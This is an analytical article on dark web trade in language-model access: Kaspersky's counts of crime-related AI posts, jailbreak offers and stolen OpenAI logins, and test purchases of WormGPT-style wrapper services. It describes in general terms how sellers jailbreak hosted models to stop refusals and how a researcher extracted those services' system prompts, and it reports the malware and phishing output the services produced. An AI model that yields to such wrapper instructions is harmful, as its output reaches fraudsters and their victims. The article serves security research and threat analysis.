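# Kaspersky's research on the dark web trade in ChatGPT and other language models for crime

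## What Kaspersky monitors and what it counted in 2023

Between September 2023 and February 2024, the cybersecurity company Kaspersky published three sets of findings on how criminals discuss, buy and sell access to language models. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers written requests. The best known at the time were the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Kaspersky found its material on the dark web, which people can reach only through anonymity software such as Tor. For some of its counts, it also used Telegram channels where criminals are active.

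Kaspersky counted messages and leaked records, so what its figures mean depends on where it looked and what it chose to include. News outlets quickly reported the figures, mostly treating them as evidence that criminals were adopting AI.

### The company and its monitoring service

Kaspersky is a Russian company founded in 1997 and best known for its antivirus software. In June 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security barred it from selling antivirus and other cybersecurity products in the United States. The bureau said the Russian government could direct Kaspersky's operations or exploit its access to customers' computers (*Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024).

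The findings on language models came from Digital Footprint Intelligence (DFI), a monitoring service that Kaspersky sells to other companies. Monitoring starts from the client's internet addresses, domain names, brand names, staff email addresses and associated keywords. Software then gathers material from public websites, underground forums, ransomware gangs' blogs and encrypted channels, and analysts sort and verify it. If a staff password or signs of a planned attack turn up, the client gets an alert. Kaspersky advertises DFI in all three press releases on language models.

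A system like this is good at finding the few posts that matter to a client, but measuring how much criminals talk about a subject requires a known and stable set of sources.

On a criminal forum, as on any other, someone starts a thread with a post and others reply. A post can be a question, a tutorial, a boast or a joke. Some posts are listings, which advertise goods or services, often with a price and a way to contact the seller.

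Kaspersky published the three releases over five months. *Suspected phishing that mimics WormGPT surfaces on the Darknet* (2023) came out on 27 September and covers websites that appeared to sell fake access to WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. *Cybercrime AI experimentation in the dark web* (2024) followed on 24 January and gives counts of posts about AI and of advertisements for ChatGPT accounts. *More than 36 million AI & gaming credentials compromised by infostealers* (2024) came out on 28 February and covers leaked logins, including 664,000 for OpenAI's services. Kaspersky also published a longer report, *Shadowy innovation*, on DFI's website to accompany the January release.

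### Nearly 3,000 posts and 249 offers

In the January release, Kaspersky reported nearly 3,000 dark web posts in 2023 about illegal uses of ChatGPT or about tools that rely on AI. Monthly posts peaked in March, and the discussion continued through the rest of the year. Kaspersky gave no reason for the peak, but OpenAI's launch of GPT-4 that month, a much stronger model than its predecessor, probably set off much of the discussion. In February 2024, Kaspersky linked a March jump in demand for ChatGPT accounts to that launch.

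Alisa Kulishenko, an analyst at DFI, said people often discussed malware and the processing of stolen user data, including files from infected devices. Forum members shared jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. They also looked for ways to misuse legitimate AI-based security tools, such as those for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its own systems. Some forums had built in automatic replies from ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Malicious GPTs such as XXXGPT and FraudGPT, which sellers advertise to criminals as chatbots without restrictions, also drew considerable attention. The release doesn't break the posts down by topic, so the share about malware is unclear.

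Press accounts of the longer report describe a few individual posts. In one, according to Cyber Security News' *3000+ Discussions on Dark Web Posts to Use ChatGPT for Illegal Purposes*, a forum member discussed using ChatGPT to create polymorphic malware, which changes its own code from one copy to the next so that antivirus software cannot recognise it by comparing it with known samples. The idea was to generate the malicious code through OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software can use the company's models. Security software would have less reason to block the traffic because it would go to a legitimate domain. Security analysts had not detected any malware that worked this way at the time, as Hackread also reported in *Dark Web Posts Expose ChatGPT Abuse Plans*.

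In another post, someone recruiting a team for carding (the fraudulent use of stolen payment cards) mentioned using AI to write code, particularly for parsing logs. A log here is the file of data that an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and other data, steals from one infected device. This use is much more modest than self-rewriting malware, and more believable. A criminal who has bought thousands of logs needs a script to pick out the card numbers or the passwords for a particular bank. A language model can write that script without a jailbreak, because the request is hard to distinguish from one for ordinary text processing.

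Kaspersky also found a forum post sharing an open-source tool that scrambles (obfuscates) commands in PowerShell, Windows' built-in scripting language, to make them harder for defenders to read. Security professionals use such tools too.

The longer report gave a separate count of 249 offers of jailbreak prompt sets during 2023. Cyber Security News and Hackread both described these as offers to sell, but Claremont Graduate University's *The AI Data Broker Economy* (2025) has the wording "to distribute and sell", which suggests that some of the sets were free. Not every prompt was for crime, since some people only wanted more precise answers, according to Ahmed in *Hundreds of ChatGPT jailbreaks for sale in shadow forums*. This fits Kaspersky's loose definition of jailbreaks in the January release as sets of prompts that "can unlock additional functionality", which would include a good deal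 of ordinary prompt-writing. DFI therefore probably saw somewhat fewer than 249 offers to sell prompts for crime. It is unknown how many offers found a buyer or how many of the prompts worked.

### What a count of posts can measure

Kaspersky counted a wide range of posts. In its January release, it first described them as "mainly discussing" illegal uses, but a few lines later it described the same total as covering posts on illegal use "or talking about tools that rely on AI technologies". Under the second description, a forum post asking which chatbot translates Russian best might count. In the version for American readers, Kaspersky (2024) dropped the broader description and presented the whole total as discussion of illegal use.

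The press then exaggerated the figure further. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Cybercrime Surge Revealed in 3000 Dark Web Posts* reported a "notable surge", although Kaspersky's release had no figure for 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only about a month of that year. TechRadar's headline was *ChatGPT malware use is growing at an alarming rate*, but Kaspersky had counted posts, not malware, and the number of posts had peaked ten months earlier.

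The number is hard to check because the releases do not give the search keywords, a list of forums, the total number of posts DFI collected or a rule for handling duplicates. Duplicates are a concern because Kaspersky acknowledged that some account advertisements appeared repeatedly across several channels, and it gave a similar warning about its figures for leaked logins. It did not mention duplicates among discussion posts.

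DFI gave more detail about its study of the dark web job market. It said it had analysed 200,000 advertisements from 2020 to 2022 and followed 155 forums, the Romanian newspaper Curierul Național reported in *Studiu Kaspersky*. The British security company Sophos, which studied criminals' views of language models at around the same time as Kaspersky, named the four forums it had read. In *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, Sophos also warned that more active discussion might be going on in less visible channels.

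Without the total, nobody can tell whether 3,000 posts is a lot. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (2026) gives some idea of scale. For that paper, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette worked with Flare, a Canadian company with a comparable monitoring service. In November 2025 Flare was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces. At that rate it would collect some 55 million posts a year, and 3,000 would be about one in 18,000. DFI's collection in 2023 may have been far smaller, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a subject can produce 3,000 posts and still be a tiny part of what criminals talk about.

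Dupont and colleagues also discarded nearly all of what their search returned. They asked Flare's AI-powered search tool, "How are AI and its malicious uses discussed?", and got 12,707 threads from the first seven months of 2025. After reviewing a summary of each one, they kept 163, or 1.3%. Some of the threads they excluded were relevant to crime, including those on making pornographic or non-consensual intimate images, which fell outside their research question. They also excluded long lists of free AI tools and schemes for automated cryptocurrency trading, which looked like bait that scammers had laid for other criminals. Kaspersky's analysts may well have screened their posts just as strictly, but the releases don't describe any screening, so readers can't tell whether the 3,000 is comparable to the 12,707 search results or to the 163 threads that were kept. The choice of unit also makes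 a large difference, since those 163 threads contained 2,264 messages, or about fourteen per thread.

Even if Kaspersky's count were free of errors, it would measure only discussion. In a February 2025 thread that Dupont and colleagues read, a forum member asks where to download "darkGPT" and is told that it sounds suspicious, like marketing to attract newcomers. Both posts are about a malicious GPT, but neither shows that anyone used one.

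A count of forum posts can overstate or understate criminal use. Police and security firms keep undercover personas on these forums and have to post regularly to keep them credible, so an unknown share of the posts comes from people who are not criminals. But a criminal who has found a profitable use for a language model has good reason to keep quiet, and someone who asks ChatGPT for a phishing email leaves no trace on any forum. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and, unlike Kaspersky, published their keyword list. They found substantial interest in generative AI but very little disruption of low-level cybercrime, so there can be many posts about a technology even when its practical effect is small.

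### Later counts by other firms

Other security companies have since published their own totals, which may not form a trend with Kaspersky's. *Dark AI*, published by the Russian firm BI.ZONE in June 2026, covered more than 7,400 posts. Over 77% of them concerned ways round the restrictions on public models. Another 22% dealt with uncensored models, which refuse nothing because someone removed the training to refuse or never added it. Only about 1%, some 75 posts, concerned the use of AI in the stages of an actual attack.

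BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) covers posts from underground forums and Telegram channels "referencing AI models and tools", but gives no collection dates. This criterion sounds even broader than Kaspersky's, yet the three shares add up to roughly 100%, with nothing left for posts that mentioned AI only in passing. BI.ZONE presumably sorted the posts further without describing how. The firm also stated that before 2025 the use of AI for attacks came up only sporadically, in isolated posts. That is hard to reconcile with Kaspersky's count of nearly 3,000 posts in 2023, unless the two companies read different forums or defined the subject differently, both of which seem likely.

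The American firm Flashpoint counted far more posts. Its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) reports over 22 million that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes in the first half of 2026. That is about 120,000 a day, nearly as many as Flare was collecting from forums and marketplaces on all subjects. Forum conversation alone can hardly account for this volume. Flashpoint also collects from closed chat channels, and it found offers of criminal AI tools concentrated on Telegram, followed by Reddit, GitHub and the text-sharing site Pastebin, with heavy spamming across them. Flashpoint used automated language analysis to identify the posts.

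Flashpoint's 2026 figure is about 15,000 times Kaspersky's 2023 figure, but this doesn't establish that criminals' talk of AI grew that much. BI.ZONE's total came out at nearly the same time as Flashpoint's and is about 3,000 times smaller than Flashpoint's. That gap comes from differences in the sources and time period chosen, the treatment of repeated advertisements, and the rule for what counts as a post about AI and crime. Any of these could also explain the increase from 2023 to 2026.

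Other firms' totals are also hard to compare. Group-IB (2026) counted only first posts, not replies, and found a rise of 371% between 2019 and 2025. It also counted 251 posts on the exploitation of language models, but the similarity to Kaspersky's 249 jailbreak offers is a coincidence. The security company Halcyon compared months instead of years. Across 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets, it found that posts mentioning AI-powered tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Cybercrime Tools Surge on Dark Web*. Comparisons within one firm's data are sounder than comparisons between firms, but a few sellers advertising heavily could easily account for a 39-fold jump in two months.

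Measuring a trend reliably would require searching the same forums for the same keywords and treating duplicates the same way every year. Even then, the number of posts could fall while criminal use of AI rose if, as Flashpoint reported, criminals increasingly run AI tools on their own machines and have less need to ask for help or buy a service in public.

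## Stolen and mass-registered ChatGPT accounts

In January 2024, Kaspersky reported that it had found about 3,000 posts advertising ChatGPT accounts during 2023, in addition to the nearly 3,000 discussion posts. A month later, it reported that criminals had posted 664,000 stolen logins for OpenAI's services on the dark web in 2023. One advertisement might offer a single account, a thousand, or a service that creates accounts on request, whereas each stolen login is one username with its password. Most of the 664,000 logins probably never appeared in an advertisement that mentioned ChatGPT.

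The number of stolen logins for a service is a poor measure of how much criminals want them. In the American version of its February release, *Infostealers compromised more than 36 million AI & gaming credentials* (2024), Kaspersky counted about 34 million stolen logins for Roblox, an online game popular with children, between 2021 and 2023. It found fewer than 150 advertisements for Roblox accounts in the same period, or fewer than one for every 225,000 logins. For ChatGPT in 2023, there was about one advertisement for every 220 stolen logins. The comparison is rough because the ChatGPT advertisements also cover newly created accounts, but it suggests that criminals saw a market for ChatGPT accounts.

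### From an infected device to a sale

Account theft usually begins when someone downloads malware by mistake. *Signing in without actually signing in*, a study by the American login software company Okta, describes a Windows computer in Israel whose user had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV. The copy contained an infostealer, which took data from a ChatGPT session along with much other data. Criminals also disguise malware and unwanted programs as AI services. Kaspersky (2026) detected more than 92,000 such attacks between January and early May 2026, about half of them disguised as ChatGPT.

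An infostealer takes whatever data it finds, including passwords saved in the browser, bank card details, cryptocurrency wallets and browsing history, according to the Singapore security company Group-IB (2023). It sends this data to its operator as a log. Many operators rent the malware from its developers and rely on other criminals to spread it, as the threat intelligence firm KELA explained in *No, OpenAI Wasn't Breached* (2025). Operators sell the logs in bulk, singly or by subscription, and give some away.

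Listings on these markets show which websites a log has passwords for, so a buyer can look for OpenAI's. The malware operator therefore need not have been interested in ChatGPT. The Canadian security company eSentire found criminals selling more than 400 logins for generative AI services a day, at around $15, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web*. Cyber Security News reported that sellers told buyers not to change any account details because the real owner might notice.

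In spring 2023, the security company Check Point described in *New ChatGPT4.0 Concerns* how criminals also got accounts by trying long lists of email addresses and passwords on OpenAI's login page, hoping that people had reused a password from another site. One seller offered a settings file that let an existing tool make 50 to 200 such attempts a minute. Another advertised a "lifetime" subscription to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for $59.99, or $24.99 for a shared account, when OpenAI charged $20 a month. Check Point thought the seller was paying with stolen cards, so the subscription might end once the cardholder noticed the charges.

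### Why buyers wanted them

A stolen paid account let its buyer use better models at someone else's expense. This mattered most in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users. An existing account also helped people in countries that OpenAI did not serve, including Russia, China and Iran. Buyers with either motive did not necessarily plan to use ChatGPT for crime.

Other buyers might want the victim's chat history, which ChatGPT stored by default. Dmitry Shestakov of Group-IB told TechTarget (*ChatGPT users at risk for credential theft*, 2023) that developers might paste in complete programs that still contained passwords, which a thief could use to break into a company's systems. According to The Hacker News, Group-IB later said that attackers "also focus on devices with access to public AI systems" to read such conversations. The worry is reasonable, but neither account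 includes a case of a thief finding such information in a chat history.

Auto-registration sellers use software to create large numbers of new accounts instead of stealing existing ones. The new accounts have no chat history and are useful because they are disposable. Cyber Security News reported that sellers offered them in bundles, each account with a limited allowance for OpenAI's API, so that a buyer could switch to the next account if OpenAI banned one for malicious activity. Someone who buys spares in advance expects to break the rules, so auto-registered accounts are better evidence of intended misuse than discounted subscriptions are. Kaspersky gave only a combined total for advertisements of stolen and auto-registered accounts.

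Both kinds of account used the same model as everyone else's, which was trained to refuse harmful requests. A criminal who bought one gained access and some anonymity, but still needed a jailbreak for anything ChatGPT would refuse.

### The 33-fold rise

Kaspersky counted about 688,000 stolen OpenAI logins from 2021 to 2023. Of these, 664,000 were from 2023, a 33-fold increase over 2022. These figures imply about 20,000 for 2022 and 4,000 for 2021.

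ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so many of the earlier logins must be for OpenAI's other services, such as its API. Kaspersky compared a year in which almost nobody had a ChatGPT account with one in which tens of millions of people did, so a large rise was almost inevitable.

Group-IB's monthly figures show the same pattern. The company found 74 logs with OpenAI logins in June 2022, according to *100,000 ChatGPT Account Details Discovered on Dark Web by Cybersecurity Firm* (2023). Dark Reading's *100K+ Infected Devices Leak ChatGPT Accounts to the Dark Web* reported that the number reached 2,766 in December, ChatGPT's first full month, passed 11,000 in January and rose to 26,802 in May 2023.

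Over the same three years, Kaspersky also counted about 1,160,000 stolen logins for Canva, a graphic design service, and 839,000 for Grammarly, a writing assistant. Both totals are higher than OpenAI's, but nearly all of OpenAI's stolen logins came in a single year, when its count may well have been the highest of the three. Kaspersky classed all three as AI services. The theft of ChatGPT passwords is not much better evidence that criminals were adopting AI than the theft of Canva passwords, which few people would interpret that way.

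The duplicates Kaspersky warned of can arise when malware steals the same login more than once or when criminals repost it. The true number of accounts was therefore probably below 664,000, but Kaspersky did not estimate how far below. If duplicates were equally common in both years, the 33-fold rise would still hold.

Kaspersky also did not say how many of the logins still worked. Its later *Over a million banking accounts compromised* reports that 74% of the stolen payment cards its DFI team found in 2025 were still valid in March 2026. Passwords are easier to change than cards, so the share of ChatGPT logins that still worked could be quite different.

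Kaspersky gauged demand by counting posts that offered or sought logs with ChatGPT accounts. The number of posts jumped in March 2023, then settled at about the level for other AI services. Because the count includes posts from both sellers and buyers, the jump could partly reflect sellers who hoped GPT-4 would bring them customers. Check Point also saw the trade pick up in March, especially in paid accounts.

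### Devices, logs and OpenAI's reply

Group-IB's totals are lower than Kaspersky's, largely because the two companies counted different things. Group-IB found 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins between June 2022 and May 2023. In its next report, Group-IB (2024) counted more than 225,000 logs for January to October 2023. The two periods overlap by five months, so the totals cannot be added together.

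A log normally corresponds to one device, and Group-IB's figures support this. The company counted more than 130,000 infected devices from June to October 2023, 36% more than in the preceding five months, which implies about 96,000 from January to May. The total is roughly 226,000, almost exactly the number of logs. Kaspersky counted logins, and one device can hold several if a family shares it or its owner has separate accounts for home and work.

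Responding to Group-IB's first report in June 2023, OpenAI told TechTarget that the findings were the result of "commodity malware on people's devices and not an OpenAI breach", and that it was investigating the exposed accounts. The malware explanation fits the evidence, since Group-IB had found the logins in infostealer logs alongside the victims' passwords for other sites.

In February 2025, someone using the name emirking claimed on the criminal site BreachForums to have more than 20 million OpenAI logins. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that its systems had been compromised, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Finds No Evidence of Breach*. KELA checked the 30 logins that the seller had posted as a sample and found all of them already in its own collection of infostealer data, from 14 different sources, so at least the sample was recycled. It is doubtful that the other 20 million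 existed, because KELA had collected only a little over 3 million compromised OpenAI accounts in all of 2024.

KELA also found one password from the sample, "Chatgpt999", with ten different email addresses in its data. It treated this as a warning about weak passwords, but someone may have registered those accounts in bulk. If so, infostealers may sometimes be stealing credentials from people who mass-register accounts.

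### Counts from 2024 to 2026

IBM (2026) and the threat intelligence company SOCRadar have also published totals for 2025. IBM counted ChatGPT logins that infostealers had exposed, and SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) covered OpenAI and other AI platforms.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 2023 | OpenAI logins, possibly with duplicates | 664,000 |
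| Group-IB | June 2022 to May 2023 | Infected devices with ChatGPT logins | 101,134 |
| Group-IB | January to October 2023 | Logs with ChatGPT logins | Over 225,000 |
| KELA | 2024 | Compromised OpenAI accounts | Over 3 million |
| IBM | 2025 | ChatGPT logins for sale | Over 300,000 |
| SOCRadar | 2025 | OpenAI login records | Over 3.1 million |

SOCRadar's total for the same year is ten times IBM's. IBM counted only logins it found for sale, whereas SOCRadar counted records in logs, including those for API accounts. SOCRadar's data came from about 704,000 infected machines, an average of more than four OpenAI records per machine. IBM told Hurley (2026), in *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials*, that its total was about the same as the year before, whereas comparing Kaspersky's figure for 2023 with SOCRadar's for 2025 would suggest a near fivefold rise.

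All these totals also depend on how widely particular infostealers are spreading. SOCRadar's quarterly count for AI and developer platforms fell from 953,000 in early 2025 to 553,000 in the third quarter, after a police operation in May against Lumma, the most common infostealer at the time. The count was back up to 857,000 by the end of the year. Group-IB likewise attributed the rise it saw in 2023 to a general increase in infections.

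### Session tokens and API keys

By 2026 thieves often did not need a password to enter an account. When someone logs in, the website stores a session token in the browser to keep them logged in, and a criminal who copies a valid token can often skip both the password and any second security check. An API key is a string of characters that lets software call a model, with the usage billed to the key's owner.

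In August 2026, someone released logs from 5,871 infected machines for free on Telegram, and Okta examined them. It found 561 session tokens for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and 164 of these had not expired. It also found 24 working API keys for four AI services. Okta concluded that most of the machines held AI-related tokens, but this is true only if Google's general login, which also opens Gmail, is counted. The Anthropic tokens came from 404 machines, or about 7% of the total.

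Even one of the 24 keys could lead to a large loss. One AI testing organisation lost $600,000 in credits to a single stolen key. Malware developers have begun to respond to this incentive. In February 2026 an IBM specialist told Hurley there was no indication that infostealers were singling out AI desktop applications. Okta has since described newer versions with specific rules for finding OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

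Resellers can also get access without stealing an individual user's account. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes services that sell access to leading models at discounts of up to 90%. One of them, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users. It used the free credits that Amazon gives to new cloud customers, which it had probably obtained through fraudulent registrations, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. This is much like the auto-registration that Kaspersky saw in 2023, except that customers now buy use of the model and never handle the accounts. Okta also recorded more than 105,000 attempts in one month to sign up for an AI video company's free trial, all from 251 IP addresses.

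Customers of such services take a risk, since the reseller can read every prompt they send, as ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* pointed out. Many may simply want a cheaper subscription, or live in China, where the American models are unavailable, but the trade also reaches criminals. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a forum seller offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and the American security company Rapid7 found in 2026 that free tools and stolen access to legitimate services were often still the default at the cheap end of the criminal AI market.

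## What buyers of WormGPT and similar services received

From mid-2023, criminals who did not want to jailbreak ChatGPT themselves could turn to malicious GPTs, of which WormGPT became the best known.

WormGPT's creator, who called himself Last, announced it in March 2023 on Hack Forums, an English-language forum with a busy trade in hacking tools. He released it in June, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a study for the security company Cato Networks. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000. WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a fairly small model that the research group EleutherAI released for free in 2021. Last said he had trained it further on malware-related data, but he kept the data secret, so nobody could check his claim.

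On 8 August 2023, Krebs on Security (2023), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, published an interview with Last, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had previously sold an infostealer on the same forum. He said roughly 200 customers had paid for WormGPT, and that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", apart from its large dataset. The remark is fairly believable because sellers rarely talk down their own product.

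By then Last had started adding restrictions. He said WormGPT now blocked requests about murder, kidnapping, drug trafficking, child pornography, ransomware and financial crime. He was also trying to block business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to pay a false invoice. WormGPT had become notorious for this because the security firm SlashNext had asked it for such an email in July and found the result "remarkably persuasive". Yet in late July Last was still telling forum members that WormGPT would write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

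WormGPT closed on the day the interview appeared, and its authors blamed the media attention.

### Kaspersky's suspected fakes

Seven weeks later, Kaspersky reported that DFI had found websites and advertisements on dark web forums and in Telegram channels that appeared to sell fake access to WormGPT. The sites differed in design and price. Some took cards or bank transfers, whereas WormGPT's author had originally asked for cryptocurrency. Some advertised a trial version but required payment to access it. WormGPT's authors had warned of fakes and explained how to check whether an offer was genuine.

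Differences in design and price show that there were several sellers, but some could have been resellers with working access. A "trial" that requires payment is more suspicious. WormGPT's closure in August, which Kaspersky did not mention, would have been a better reason for doubt, because anyone still taking money for the original afterward was probably selling a copy or nothing. However, Kaspersky did not say when it had found the sites.

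Alisa Kulishenko, the DFI analyst, acknowledged that on the dark web "it is impossible to distinguish malicious resources with absolute certainty". Kaspersky did not report making a test purchase, which would have settled much of the question. Kulishenko suggested that the fakes might indicate how popular such tools were among criminals. Fraudsters copy names that people search for, so the fake sites are reasonable evidence of demand for WormGPT, but they are poor evidence of its use because anyone who paid one did not receive the tool.

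### Buying the services

Lin, Liao and colleagues at Indiana University tried to buy malicious GPTs for their 2024 USENIX Security paper, *Malla*. They searched nine forums and marketplaces for 145 keywords related to language models and found 13,353 listings from the end of November 2022 to October 2023. After sorting these with GPT-4 and checking the results by hand, they found only 25 that advertised malicious GPTs. The 25 listings covered 14 services, and a single seller had posted 11 of them. The trade in malicious GPTs was thus much smaller than Kaspersky's 2023 count of 249 jailbreak offers might suggest.

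The researchers always asked for a free sample first. They got two services that way and bought seven more. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when they asked what it could do, and refused to sell. They also paid cryptocurrency for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites advertised automatic access by email after payment, but they received nothing. Other people complained on forums that they had also paid for WormGPT and received nothing.

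Three of the ten payments that Lin and colleagues describe bought nothing. BLACKHATGPT, at $199 a month, was the most expensive of the 14 services. The sellers may have guessed that the buyers were researchers, but that is a weak explanation for sites that advertised automatic delivery. The team may have paid for WormGPT after it closed, or through one of the fakes that Kaspersky described. One WormGPT storefront in the paper's references is titled "WormGPT v4 is here!", and Last probably had nothing to do with it.

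Lin and colleagues also estimated WormGPT's revenue from one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address, which received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The estimate is shaky, but WormGPT was a small business in any case. Payments continued for five weeks after WormGPT had supposedly closed, so someone was still collecting money in its name. The 57 Ethereum payments averaged only $27, less than half the cheapest monthly price that Simonovich gives, although the researchers said they had checked the amounts against WormGPT's prices. But 84 payments are too few for the 200 customers Last claimed, unless many paid another way.

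### Who supplied the model

The services that buyers did receive depended on models made by others. A wrapper sends each customer's request to one of these models, usually on another company's computers, with added instructions meant to stop the model from refusing. That company can close the seller's account or withdraw the model. The developer of a downloadable uncensored model can't cut off access in this way, because people run the model themselves.

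Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, from which Lin and colleagues found that they used two older OpenAI models, Davinci-003 and Davinci-002. XXXGPT ran on Poe, a website for hosting chatbots, where its page listed GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. For services with their own websites, the researchers recorded the network traffic, and they concluded that BadGPT also used GPT-3.5. Requests to EscapeGPT contained the model name "gpt-3.5-turbo" and the setting "jailbreak=gpt-evil".

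EscapeGPT, DarkGPT and FreedomGPT sent requests through servers that could have hidden which model was answering. To identify it, the researchers repeatedly sent 20 malicious requests to six candidate models and trained a program to recognize which model wrote each answer. The program's precision and recall were both 0.87 in testing, and its results for the three services matched the other clues. Because it could only choose among the six candidates, that match is stronger evidence than the program's results alone.

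Six of the nine services ran on OpenAI's models. FreedomGPT used a downloadable uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2, while CodeGPT and MakerGPT were just jailbreak prompts, sold for ten of Hack Forums' own tokens. Lin and colleagues called OpenAI's Davinci models uncensored because they answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. But the models were available only through OpenAI, so WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired them in January 2024.

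### How good the output was

The researchers sent each service 31 malicious requests, three times each. The requests came from screenshots in the sellers' advertisements, so the test should have favored the products. The table shows the share of code requests that produced code with no compilation errors, and the share of phishing requests that produced a readable email that passed a spam filter.

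| Service | Price | Model | Code that compiled | Emails that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 29% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 0% |
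| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Uncensored Llama 2 | 21% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 11% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |

Higher prices did not mean better output. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did worse on both code and emails than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all used GPT-3.5, yet their code compiled 67%, 22% and 5% of the time, respectively. The sellers' jailbreaks probably account for most of that difference, since when a jailbreak failed, the model refused requests as ChatGPT would, even for a customer paying $90 a month.

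Because code that compiles may still be useless to a criminal, two security professionals examined 30 samples that had compiled and that VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, had not flagged. Half came from the nine services and half from free chatbots. The reviewers judged 26 of them malicious, with functions such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies.

The services did much worse when the researchers asked them to attack two known flaws in VICIdial, an open-source call-centre system. Of the 50 programs they produced, 22 compiled and none worked. Most of the 22 just printed a description of the flaw or fetched the web page about it. Seven programs succeeded against WebGoat, which is deliberately insecure software for teaching, so the services could produce textbook attacks but not adapt them to a real product.

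The phishing emails were not especially convincing either. Lin and colleagues showed 83 people in the United States genuine emails, emails written by malicious GPTs and phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. Participants recognised 78% of the malicious GPTs' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older ones. They also mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing, so they seem to have been suspicious in general. The emails had no sender addresses or links, which often help people recognise real phishing. Even so, the study is better evidence than SlashNext's opinion of a single email, and it suggests that these tools wrote somewhat less convincing phishing than criminals were already sending.

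Buyers could also have got much of this for nothing. Lin and colleagues compared the services' code with code that GPT-3.5 wrote in response to jailbreak prompts freely available online. Some samples were nearly identical, and one pair differed only in the comments.

The researchers then looked for the services' output in real attacks. VirusTotal had no earlier record of any of the malicious code, and none of the 71 real emails and 36,343 real web pages they checked closely matched the services' phishing emails and pages. These results tell us little about harm, because a language model words its answers differently each time, 71 emails is a tiny sample, and a criminal would usually edit the text. Test purchases can show what a seller delivered and how well it worked for the researchers, but not what other customers did with it in attacks.

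### The name outlives the product

The security company Trend Micro also concluded that most malicious GPTs were wrappers. In May 2024 it said WormGPT was the only criminal language model it had found, and it called EscapeGPT and BlackHatGPT jailbreaking services, according to SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024). Two months later it said the same of many new chatbots on Telegram, though their sellers often did not admit it, as Barcelona reported in *Cybercriminal abuse of generative AI on the rise*. By January 2026, Trend Micro had found that many "uncensored" services soon disappeared and that those that lasted mostly bypassed the restrictions on mainstream models, SecurityBrief UK reported. Wrappers make commercial sense because their sellers benefit from the large sums that AI companies spend on their models.

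Criminals who want an uncensored model need sellers less and less. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues identified 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They also found experienced forum members helping others to replace WormGPT and FraudGPT cheaply. But the total includes Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model with over 19 million downloads, which counts as uncensored because Mistral AI released it without safeguards. Most of the people who downloaded it presumably had no interest in crime.

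But sellers kept using WormGPT's name. Simonovich got access to two Telegram chatbots that sellers had advertised as WormGPT on BreachForums, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Both produced a phishing email and a script for collecting passwords from Windows 11. He then used his own jailbreaks to extract their system prompts, the standing instructions that a seller gives the model.

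The 2025 chatbot's output identified its model as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Chatbots can be wrong about which model they are, so this is not proof, but Simonovich also extracted instructions for getting round Grok's restrictions. A few days later the seller had changed the prompt to try to stop it leaking. The 2024 chatbot had instructions not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model", another of Mistral AI's downloadable models. This is stronger evidence, because the seller would have had little reason to mention Mixtral if the chatbot ran on something else. That chatbot's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, but Simonovich did not report how many had paid.

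In September 2025, another seller began advertising "WormGPT 4". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it on sale for $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life. Its developers would not say which model they used. The "4" does not show that it descends from the original, since the storefront called "WormGPT v4" that Lin and colleagues found was already online by June 2024.

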